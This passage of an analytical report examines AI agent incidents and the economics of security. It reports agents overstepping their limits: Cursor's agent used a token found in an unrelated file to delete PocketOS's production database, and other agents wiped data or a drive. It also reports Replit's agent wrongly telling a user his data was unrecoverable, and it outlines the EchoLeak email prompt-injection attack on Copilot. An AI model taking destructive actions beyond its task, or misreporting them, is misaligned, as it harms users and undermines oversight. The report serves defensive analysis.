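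Salesloft kept those tokens in its own cloud environment. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, attackers had access to its account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

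The breach depended on where Salesloft kept the tokens and what else could lead an attacker to them. The attacker didn't have to trick the chatbot, and any conventional program whose maker stored the same tokens in the same place would have exposed the same data. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that Salesloft managed deployment credentials in GitHub, so the security of its cloud environment depended on the security of its GitHub account. Customers probably thought of Drift as just another approved Salesforce app, but their data was only as safe as Salesloft's cloud.

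Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. With help from the security firm Mandiant, Salesloft replaced credentials, removed the personal access tokens that had given individuals access to GitHub, and reduced privileges, as any software company might after a break-in.

### Four agents that deleted live data

The best documented accident of 2026 happened on 24 April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A Cursor coding agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to send one request to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. That request deleted the production database.

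PocketOS's founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but the process for creating a token didn't make the difference obvious, and "the path of least resistance" produced one with too much access. Railway's dashboard let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, while its programming interface (API) deleted the volume immediately.

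Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how much protection Railway offered. Crane complains that Railway had no scoped tokens. Abdelwahab lists levels of token scope, but these mostly limit which projects a token can reach, and Crane also wanted limits on what it could do there. Even without those limits, a token restricted to the staging environment should have stopped this deletion. Crane also believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, but according to Abdelwahab they only appeared to be unavailable, and Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere.

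Crane wrote the post a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and three months of reservations seemed lost. That Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that the data was back by 30 April. The harm was therefore serious disruption and a lot of manual work, less than Crane's post alone would suggest. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API, as *Undoable volume deletes* (Railway, 2026) describes.

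Replit's accident in July 2025 also came from a missing barrier between test and production. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit then used the same database for previews, testing and production, so any mistake during development could reach live data. Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, although the application was a demo. The agent wrongly told him that the data couldn't be recovered, but he recovered it, according to Fortune (2025).

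Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and production. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a full investigation, NDTV reported. Replit now prevents its agent from modifying the production database. However, when a user publishes an app, structural changes from the development database carry over, including deleted tables and columns. The user has a chance to notice these changes before publishing, but one who doesn't check could still lose live data.

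Accounts of a December 2025 outage at Amazon differ on whether to blame the AI agent or the person using it. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding agent Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) relays their account, in which one service was down for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Amazon blames a misconfigured role, "not AI", and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It adds that the outage affected only its tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption.

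These accounts are compatible, since the agent could have chosen a destructive action and the role could have allowed it. Kiro's defaults were sound but failed because of the permissions involved. It normally needs approval from two people before it pushes changes, but it had its operator's permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* that Kiro also asks before taking any action by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". One insider said that engineers had let the agent work without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

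The least documented deletion happened on a home computer. In The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), a photographer in Greece describes using Google's Antigravity to build a program for sorting pictures. He had turned on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking, and a command meant to clear the project's cache apparently wiped the whole drive instead. Most of the files were also on another drive. Google confirmed only that it knew of the report and was investigating, so the explanation rests on the user's account and the agent's messages. Other users reported that Antigravity had deleted parts of their projects.

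All four agents could make a destructive change that their task did not require. Zhong and colleagues found the same problem more widely. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks they studied, 42% caused harm outside the project the agent was working on. Of the cases where they could tell whether the user had recovered, 40% involved a permanent loss.

They also built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. These are the designers' own tests, but they suggest that an undo function can make an agent safer without slowing it down. However, YoloFS covers files on the user's computer, so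 it would not have stopped the agent's request to Railway, and an undo function cannot reverse the leak of a password.

### Asana's leak between customers

Asana, which makes work management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could reach their Asana data through third-party AI applications. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have let users of the server see other organisations' projects and tasks. The bug had apparently existed since the launch, according to UpGuard (2025), a security company that has published parts of Asana's notice to customers. There is no sign that anyone exploited the bug or looked at another organisation's data.

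Each user's access limited what the bug could expose, but the data at risk could still have included team details, discussions and uploaded files, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana warned potentially affected customers on 16 June, twelve days after finding the bug.

This was a failure to keep customers' data separate, a familiar problem in any software that serves many companies. It could happen without any model misbehaving, regardless of the number of agents. Customers that didn't connect agents to Asana through the new server seem to have avoided the problem, since Asana notified the organisations whose staff had used the server.

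Asana's *MCP Server* documentation describes the server as an experimental beta, provided "as is", in which customers may encounter bugs. Asana therefore let customers use real data with a product it considered unfinished. That suggests the company valued an early release, but it isn't evidence that anyone skipped a test to meet a deadline.

### Demonstrations against Copilot and OpenClaw

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs showed that a single email from outside could make Copilot leak whatever data it was working with, without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack relied on the three conditions that Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

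Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* reports that Copilot's default configuration probably left most organisations that used it exposed. Companies could choose stricter settings by labelling sensitive material to restrict its use or by stopping Copilot from drawing on external emails. But many would find an email assistant much less useful if it ignored mail from customers. Microsoft therefore had an obvious commercial reason to choose the open default, although neither Aim Labs nor Microsoft gives this as the cause.

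Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished fixing it in May. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it and customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim Labs sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has an interest in making the danger seem general, but Microsoft's patch confirms that the flaw was real.

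The evidence on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, also comes from tests. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran 47 attack scenarios on it with six models. OpenClaw resisted between 17% and 83% of the attacks, depending on the model. Its protection came mainly from the model's own refusals, and it did worst when an attack tried to reach files outside its permitted folder.

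The researchers then added a layer that checked each action and asked a person to approve the risky ones. It stopped up to eight more attacks, or 17% of the total, which raised the range across models to between 19% and 92%. A deployer who chose the weakest model and added human approval would still have stopped far fewer attacks than one who chose the strongest model without it. These were simulated attacks in a test folder, so they can't be used to estimate how often real users are harmed.

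### The cases side by side

| Case | Design choice | Harm | Who bore it | Evidence of commercial motive | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift (attack) | Supplier held customers' tokens in a cloud environment that depended on GitHub | Theft of business records and credentials | Drift's customers, and people named in their records | None | Tokens revoked, access tightened |
| PocketOS (accident) | Token with full access, deletion without undo | 30 hours of disruption | PocketOS, rental companies and their customers | Railway admits the easiest path gave too much access | 48-hour undo added to the API |
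| Replit (accident) | One database for testing and production | About 100 hours of work | The user | None | Databases separated |
| Amazon Kiro (accident) | Agent had an engineer's broad permissions | 13-hour outage of one service | Amazon and users of that service | None for the permissions | Amazon blamed a misconfigured role |
| Google Antigravity (accident) | Commands ran without approval | Contents of a drive, mostly backed up | The user | Mode that avoids interruptions, chosen by the user | Google said it was investigating |
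| Asana (accident) | New interface failed to separate customers | Possible exposure of work data | Customers who used the interface | Early release as a beta | Server taken down, bug fixed |
| EchoLeak (demonstration) | Assistant read outside email alongside private data | None known | Nobody | None, though the default made Copilot more useful | Microsoft fixed the flaw |
| OpenClaw (demonstration) | Protection left mainly to the model | None, simulated attacks | Nobody | None | Researchers tested an approval layer |

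None of these cases depended on how several agents were connected. The ServiceNow case, by contrast, did, because a planted ticket caused one agent to recruit another, but it too was a demonstration. In the attack and most of the accidents, the deciding fault was a stolen credential, a login with too much access, or a failure to separate customers or environments. Security engineers knew about all of these problems long before companies used agents. A deployer with limited time would do better to check its agents' permissions than to change how they are connected.

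This may partly reflect which systems companies were running. Datadog's records suggest that most agents were still simple, so teams of agents had fewer opportunities to fail in public.

An ordinary fault can also become more dangerous when an agent is involved. The token at PocketOS was in a file, and a conventional script would have left it there because nobody had programmed it to look. The agent found and used it while searching for a way past an obstacle. In the Drift theft, by contrast, the attackers targeted the tokens directly, so replacing the chatbot with a simple web form that used the same connections would have made no difference.

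### How much the cases reveal about motive

Of these companies, Railway comes closest to explaining an insecure choice. According to Abdelwahab's article, users got powerful tokens because the narrower ones were harder to recognise, and the API deleted things immediately because automated deployment scripts had long relied on it to carry out their requests. Both choices made the product convenient for developers, and neither reason given was to save money at customers' expense. Railway had built for engineers who knew what they were deleting, and kept the design as agents began to use it.

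Crane's stronger accusation is that the whole industry is connecting agents to live systems faster than it is making those connections safe. Railway had promoted its own MCP server the day before the deletion, which fits the accusation. But Crane was an angry customer in the middle of a crisis and had no access to Railway's internal decisions.

Crane stresses that PocketOS was paying for Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, and had given it explicit safety rules. The incident therefore also doesn't fit the simplest commercial explanation, in which a company buys a cheap agent and suffers for it. The saving was a few minutes of time, because nobody checked what a token could do.

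Railway changed its API within days to add a protection its dashboard already had, and Masad wrote that Replit had worked over a weekend to start separating its databases. A safer design was evidently feasible in both cases, so the expense of building it is a weak explanation for its absence. Pressure on engineers' time is a better one, because a small task can wait for years if nothing has gone wrong and customers are asking for new features, though outsiders couldn't distinguish this from simple oversight.

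### What public reports leave out

Zhong and colleagues collected 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor. If Claude Code had about 2.6 times as many users as Cursor, the two products would have the same number of reports per user. The researchers don't know how many people used each product, or how many tasks the agents completed without damage. Also, 205 of the 290 reports in the collection came from GitHub's issue pages, so a product whose users report problems to a private help desk would look safer than it is.

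Some harms, such as a deleted database, are much easier to notice than others. Among the users whose awareness Zhong and colleagues could determine, 83% noticed the harm immediately. In the 8% of cases where the affected user never noticed, security researchers reported the harm, which was typically the silent theft of credentials. The prominence of deletions in public reports is therefore weak evidence that accidents outnumber thefts. Publicity makes the imbalance worse, because Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, while a small company can't report a leak it never discovers.

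Companies then choose what to disclose. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account. In a later summary, Mandiant reported that the attackers had used personal access tokens, but not how they got them. Asana did not tell The Register how many customers its bug had affected, and its first incident report gave no details of the coding error. Amazon's internal report on Kiro never became public. These companies may have had good legal or security reasons for saying little, but the missing details are often the ones needed to trace a fault to a decision.

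Motives are rarely on record. An investigator can use logs to find the request that deleted a volume, but the decision to leave the undo function for later may never have been written down, and a company facing lawsuits has no incentive to publish it. The lack of documented commercial motives in these cases is therefore not evidence that cost and speed had no influence.

### What a useful incident report would contain

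A report that could help settle the question would record:

- the actions the agent took, from logs, with its later explanations kept separate
- the permissions it had, the permissions the task needed, and whether the difference came from a default or from someone's decision
- which safeguards were switched on, and what each of them did
- any safer option available at the time, its estimated cost in money, delay or lost tasks, and the reason for not using it
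- the harm to each group affected, including people who weren't customers, and how much of it the company reversed
- how many similar agents or tasks ran over the same period without an incident

Suppose the online shop's agent pays 40 refunds to a stranger's card. In a typical statement, the shop would say that a customer misused the refund feature and that it has fixed the problem. In a useful one, it would explain that the refund tool accepted any card, that an engineer had proposed limiting it to the original payment method, and that a manager had postponed the two days of work until after the Christmas sale. It would add that the agent had handled 30,000 other cases since the postponement, and that the shop had checked the refunds in those cases for the same fraud. Another shop could then compare the loss with two days of an engineer's time, and a researcher would have a documented case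 of a company that put a sales deadline ahead of a safeguard.

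## Who bears the loss and who can change that

A manager who puts off a two-day security fix until after the Christmas sale may be making a good decision for the shop, because the shop keeps its sales while customers and others bear part of the loss if someone exploits the weakness in the meantime. Economists used this mismatch to explain insecure software long before companies deployed agents. They argue that suppliers gain by launching first, buyers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, and much of the damage falls on people who had no say in the design.

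### The reward for launching first

In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson argued that software companies often have good commercial reasons to launch early and fix security later. A program becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and customers who have built their work around it find it expensive to leave. A careful rival that launches six months later may therefore have no customers, even if its product is better. Anderson added that companies building platforms need to attract developers, so they tend to leave out protections that make developers' work harder. Sample code that turns off approval requests fits this pattern.

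The argument is weaker for deployers. An online shop that sells kettles won't dominate its market by being first with a support agent. If it waits, it mostly loses the wages the agent would have saved. If the agent would finish 6,000 cases a month and each saves $5 of staff time, a month of extra testing costs $30,000, while a two-day delay costs about $2,000. Pressure to launch is therefore a better explanation for skipping months of work than for skipping days, unless the delay would run into a busy season.

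### Buyers who can't see security

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained how bad used cars can drive good ones off the market when only the seller knows which is which. The same could happen with agents. Suppose half the suppliers of support agents sell a secure agent that costs $33,000 a year to provide and is worth $40,000 to a shop. The other half sell an insecure one that costs $15,000 and is worth $20,000. A shop that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $30,000. The secure suppliers would lose at least $3,000 on every sale, so they would leave the market. Shops that would have paid $35,000 for a secure agent could then buy only insecure ones.

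Real buyers can check some of an agent's security themselves. They can plant a hidden instruction in a test email or try to talk the agent into a forbidden refund, but they have much less chance of finding out where a supplier keeps their passwords. Suppliers may not know how secure their own agents are either, because test results depend so heavily on the type of attack. In that case they aren't hiding anything, but they still can't charge extra for security they can't demonstrate.

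Akerlof also described remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Each gives the buyer something to rely on other than the seller's word.

### The part of the loss that falls on others

The earlier break-even example concerned protection that costs $90,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a compromise from 3% to 1%. Suppose a compromise would cost $9 million in all. The deployer would bear $3 million of that in repairs, legal fees and lost sales, and other people would bear $6 million. The expected yearly savings are:

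- for the deployer, 0.02 × $3 million = $60,000
- for everyone together, 0.02 × $9 million = $180,000

The protection is worth twice its price, but a deployer that bought it would be $30,000 a year worse off. The deployer would break even only if it bore half of the total loss.

The price of the protection matters as much as how the loss is split. The table compares three measures, assuming each cuts the risk by the same two percentage points.

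| Measure | Yearly cost | Worth buying for the deployer? | Worth buying for everyone together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower tools | $20,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Extra model calls | $90,000 | No | Yes |
| Extra model calls, plus unfinished tasks and engineering time | $440,000 | No | No |

Counting harm to others changes whether a protective measure is worth buying only if the measure costs between $60,000 and $180,000. A self-interested deployer would buy a cheaper one anyway, and a more expensive one isn't worth the money even when everyone's losses are counted. So an agent's lack of strong protection isn't necessarily a market failure, because that protection may simply cost too much.

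In principle, the people at risk could pay for the protection themselves. If the shop's customers would bear the whole $6 million loss, the protection is worth $120,000 a year to them, and the shop needs only a little over $30,000 to make it worthwhile. Split among 100,000 customers, that is about 30 cents each for a benefit worth $1.20. But customers would need to know about the risk and be able to check that the shop had spent the money on protection, which is the problem Akerlof described. People who aren't customers can't pay through the price. For example, the contacts in the sales records that attackers copied through Drift may never have heard of Drift.

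Anderson's best evidence that the split matters came from cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless. American banks spent less on security but suffered less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The comparison covers only a few countries, but it suggests that liability affects what a company buys as well as how much it spends.

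*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives a rule for how much a company should spend on security. It assumes that each extra dollar reduces risk by less than the one before, so a company should stop when another dollar would save less than a dollar of expected loss. For the two families of risk curve in the paper, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. With a 3% yearly chance of losing $3 million, the deployer expects to lose $90,000 a year and should spend at most about $33,000. Counting the whole $9 million loss raises that limit to about $99,000. The rule doesn't hold for every risk curve, and it assumes that a company can buy security in small amounts, but it leads to the same gap between private and shared interests.

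### Can competition make agents safer?

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more hopeful result. In this mathematical model, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. The AI model lowers their costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the firm pays for these through fines or a damaged reputation. The participants act in four steps:

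1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm negotiates its fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the firm's own safety training and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general training helps less than training on the firm's own data. The cost that remains even with perfect training is a, the size of the accident costs that training can remove is set by b, and β sets how quickly they fall.

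A firm that trains more has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Part of its gain comes from their losses, so competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

Industry profit is a low standard, though. Tsoy gives formulas without figures, but simple numbers make the difference clear. Suppose there are five firms with fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the training halves the avoidable accident costs. With the provider's contribution held fixed, the formulas give these results:

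| What the "best" level takes into account | Safety training behind each firm's product, compared with the best level |
|---|---|
| Profits of the firms and the provider | 53% more |
| Those profits and the benefit consumers get from the products | 3% less |
| The same, minus harm to consumers that is twice the firms' own accident costs | 40% less |

The last row is based on an extension in Tsoy's appendix and on the assumption that enough training could eliminate the harm to consumers. The two-to-one ratio matches the break-even example, in which others lose $6 million and the deployer loses $3 million. Depending on the standard, the same behavior by the same five firms amounts to far too much safety work or far too little.

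Counting harm to consumers doesn't always raise the best level of safety training. Training also lowers costs, so firms sell more, and more use brings more accidents. If training can't remove most of the harm, the best level may fall. Tougher competition doesn't always help either, because it reduces the profits that firms use to pay for safety.

The provider's safety training benefits every firm, but the provider receives only part of that benefit in fees. If it captures half, ρ is 0.5, and the firms also do some safety training of their own, the formulas imply that under a subscription fee it does about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. Under a fee per token, the usual way of charging for models, it does less than a fifth. The firms would all gain by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone.

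The model leaves out people outside the market, so its results can't be assumed to apply to harm to third parties. Firms in it have a reason to prevent accidents only because they pay for them. The model also leaves out attackers. Accidents become rarer as training data accumulate, but an attacker who fails with one email can write a different one. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that adopting AI won't drive any firm out of business. The "investment" in the model is training, so the results don't show whether competition leads deployers to narrow an agent's permissions or keep a person in the loop.

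### When checking costs more than the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the gap between private and shared interests to grow. They argue that computing power keeps making it cheaper to have a machine do a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time and experience. As agents take on more work than people can afford to verify, it becomes profitable for companies to deploy them unverified, keeping the gain and spreading the risk across everyone who relies on the results.

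The shop's figures fit the first half of this. Checking every case costs about seven times as much as the agent's tokens, and if tokens became 90% cheaper, checking would cost 67 times as much as the tokens. The higher ratio alone is no reason to stop checking, because the checks would prevent the same losses as before. But if cheaper tokens lead the shop to give the agent ten times as many cases, the checks will cost $40,000 a month and the shop may not be able to find the staff to do them.

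Catalini and colleagues also warn that automation removes the junior jobs in which people learn to judge such work, and that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both miss the same errors. The evidence on coding agents is more encouraging, since Anthropic's classifier blocked many more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Some safeguards also reduce the need for verification, as when a shop can reverse refunds or pays them only to the original card.

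The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how many companies deploy unverified agents. The shift it predicts had not happened among the deployers Pan and colleagues surveyed in 2025, most of whom still limited how much an agent could do without human involvement.

### Security reviews by large buyers

A large company can check a supplier's security in ways that someone buying a kettle can't. Before signing a contract, its security team may send the supplier a questionnaire, request an auditor's report or test the product. In the break-even example, the protection would be worthwhile for the supplier if one such customer refused to sign without it and brought in just over $30,000 a year in profit.

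There is some evidence that internal security rules change architectures. A few of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed wrote their own code partly because company rules banned certain outside libraries. Large customers also seem to influence defaults. Anthropic, for example, gave enterprise customers extra time to review auto mode before making it their default.

Neither example involves a buyer that refused to sign until a supplier redesigned its agent. Such negotiations may be common, but companies rarely disclose them. Pressure from customers who complain after a failure, as they did at Railway and Replit, is better documented.

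A review can also miss the weakness that matters. Someone assessing Drift might have spent hours checking what the chatbot could say to visitors without asking where Salesloft kept the tokens for customers' Salesforce accounts. A useful questionnaire for an agent would cover which credentials the supplier holds, which other systems could expose them, and how quickly the buyer can revoke them.

### Contract terms

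A contract can place a loss on the company that controls the design or on someone else. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The bank could still lose clients over a bad mistake, but it has less reason to pay for protection than if it had to refund their losses. Asana's terms similarly shifted risk to users by offering its experimental MCP server "as is".

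In the break-even example, the $90,000 protection would pay for itself only if a contract moved at least $1.5 million of the loss from customers back to the deployer. Moving the loss between the deployer and its model provider may achieve less. In Tsoy's appendix, splitting the existing liability between them doesn't change safety investment, because the provider raises its fees to cover its share.

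That result depends on both sides understanding the risk and negotiating over it. A small shop usually accepts a platform's standard terms. If those terms cap the platform's liability at the shop's annual fees of $20,000, the platform has almost no financial stake in a $9 million loss, even one that its own default settings caused. The shop has a stake in the loss but may not be able to change those settings.

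None of this is evidence that a contract term has made an agent's architecture more secure. The most concrete example, JPMorgan's, weakens the incentive.

### Insurers' exclusions and conditions

Insurers have reacted more visibly. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) explains that ordinary liability, professional and cyber policies used to cover many AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies.

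*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three AI exclusions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to injury or damage from a company's products and completed work. A lawyer told Jergler that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions.

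*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August. No "admitted" product, meaning one with approved terms from a state-licensed insurer, was available to replace the lost cover. The figure counts records, so it doesn't show what share of companies the exclusions affect. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found exclusions spreading to errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes.

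General liability insurance was never the main protection against the shop's most likely losses, such as wrongful refunds, because they involve no injury or property damage. The exclusion would matter if the agent told a customer that a cracked kettle was safe to use and the kettle then scalded someone.

Losing cover could make a deployer more careful. Suppose an insurer had been paying $2 million of the deployer's $3 million loss, for a premium that didn't depend on how the agent worked. The protection would then save the deployer only $20,000 a year, because most of the benefit would go to the insurer. If the policy excluded the loss, the protection would save the deployer $60,000 a year. But the exclusion can only encourage more care if the deployer knows about it. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing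 AI risk, argues that many companies have lost cover without realising it. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the problem, but a clause added at renewal is easy to miss.

Exclusions can also leave victims worse off. If the deployer owes customers $2 million and has only $500,000, the customers lose the other $1.5 million. A company that can't lose more than it owns also has less reason to prevent a loss larger than that.

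An insurer that inspects the agent and charges less for a safer one would do more for security, because the deployer would pay a lower premium every year. Insurers don't yet have the data to do this well. Lyons points out that there is little loss history, and that one faulty AI system can produce thousands of identical claims at once. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that the start-up Harbor raised $10 million to monitor each of a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk itself. That would tie insurance to a control in the architecture, but it is still a business plan.

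Even accurate premiums reflect only what the deployer would have to pay. If the law leaves $6 million of the harm with other people, protection can't reduce expected claims by more than $60,000 a year, so an insurer has no reason to offer a larger discount.

The wording will probably cause disputes too. ISO's broad form excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI. It is unclear whether the same words in a cyber policy would apply to the Drift theft, in which the attackers never had to trick the chat agent. Lyons expects many arguments over how far the exclusions reach. Deployers should ask their insurers about specific events, such as a stolen agent credential or a mistaken payment, before one happens.

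So far, insurers have changed who pays for AI losses, but there is no documented case of a deployer redesigning an agent to get or keep insurance.

### The EU's revised product liability rules

The EU updated its 1985 rules on liability for defective products in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must put the new directive, 2024/2853, into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. ActuIA explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

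The company also can't reduce its liability by blaming a hacker who exploited a security defect in its product. That makes the directive relevant to attacks as well as accidents. But it covers only some kinds of loss:

| Loss | Could the person or company claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| An agent calls a cracked kettle safe and a customer gets burned | Possibly, if the agent was defective |
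| A coding agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| A coding agent deletes a company's database | No, because the data were for professional use |
| A fraudster talks an agent into a refund | No, because the shop lost only money |
| An attacker steals customers' home addresses | Not for the loss of privacy alone |

The directive protects people much like the photographer in Greece whose drive Antigravity apparently wiped. Under the new rules, a similar loss might support a claim for personal pictures but not for those used for work. Turning on a mode that runs commands without asking could also weaken the claim. EU data protection law covers the theft of home addresses instead, and it already lets people seek compensation and regulators impose fines.

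The directive mainly affects companies that sell agents. A shop that uses one to answer its own support emails isn't selling it, and its typical losses are financial. Any pressure for a safer design would therefore have to come from the shop's supplier. Free, open-source software developed outside a business is exempt, so a deployer that builds on such software may have no supplier to hold liable.

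Europe has dropped a further proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from careless use of AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI system. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

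The revised directive is too recent to have produced court rulings or documented changes to agents. Tsoy's model gives some reason to expect an effect. In the model, new liability raises safety investment when that investment can prevent most of the harm. Otherwise, the extra cost mainly cuts profits, leaving companies with less to spend on safety.

### Official guidance

The US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand released joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA 2026). The full text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. It recommends "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature.

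One of their scenarios closely resembles the online shop. A company uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up accounts. The company adds an outside supplier's scheduling component without a proper review and checks permissions only when the system starts. An attacker who takes over the component can use sensitive account functions and, because nothing separates the agents, can also reach those that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend that the company check permission for every request, isolate the agents from one another and give each only the access its task requires.

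In another scenario, a company has a commercial motive for giving a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. It wants "to reduce friction", but an attacker later uses that access to approve payments. The agencies invented the scenario, so it isn't evidence of how companies behave, but it suggests that the agencies see convenience as a cause of insecure designs.

The agencies' advice on architecture is sensible but needs testing in each case. They recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. But Hagag and colleagues found that dividing work among specialist agents can make the team more likely to carry out a malicious user's request, so separation might stop some attackers while helping others. The agencies also rely on human approval for actions that would do serious damage or be hard to reverse. They sensibly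 let the system's designers, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval, but they don't address what happens when reviewers stop reading the requests.

A small company would struggle to apply all of the guidance, which contains more than a hundred recommendations without estimates of their cost or an order of priority. Companies had also gone beyond its advice to limit agents to non-sensitive tasks before the guidance appeared. Many of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey retrieved confidential data, which is hard to describe as a non-sensitive task.

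Private companies do not have to follow the guidance. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that most initiatives to manage AI risk are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. There is no published evidence that any deployer has changed an agent's architecture because of the agencies' advice, though a company that did so might never mention it.

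The advice could have more influence through people who can make a company lose money for ignoring it. A large buyer could copy the recommendations on permissions into its questionnaire, an insurer could make them a condition of cover, and a court might ask why a company ignored them. The shop could start by asking its platform supplier two questions based on the support-ticket scenario, whether the system checks permission on every request and whether the agent that reads tickets can reach the one that pays refunds.
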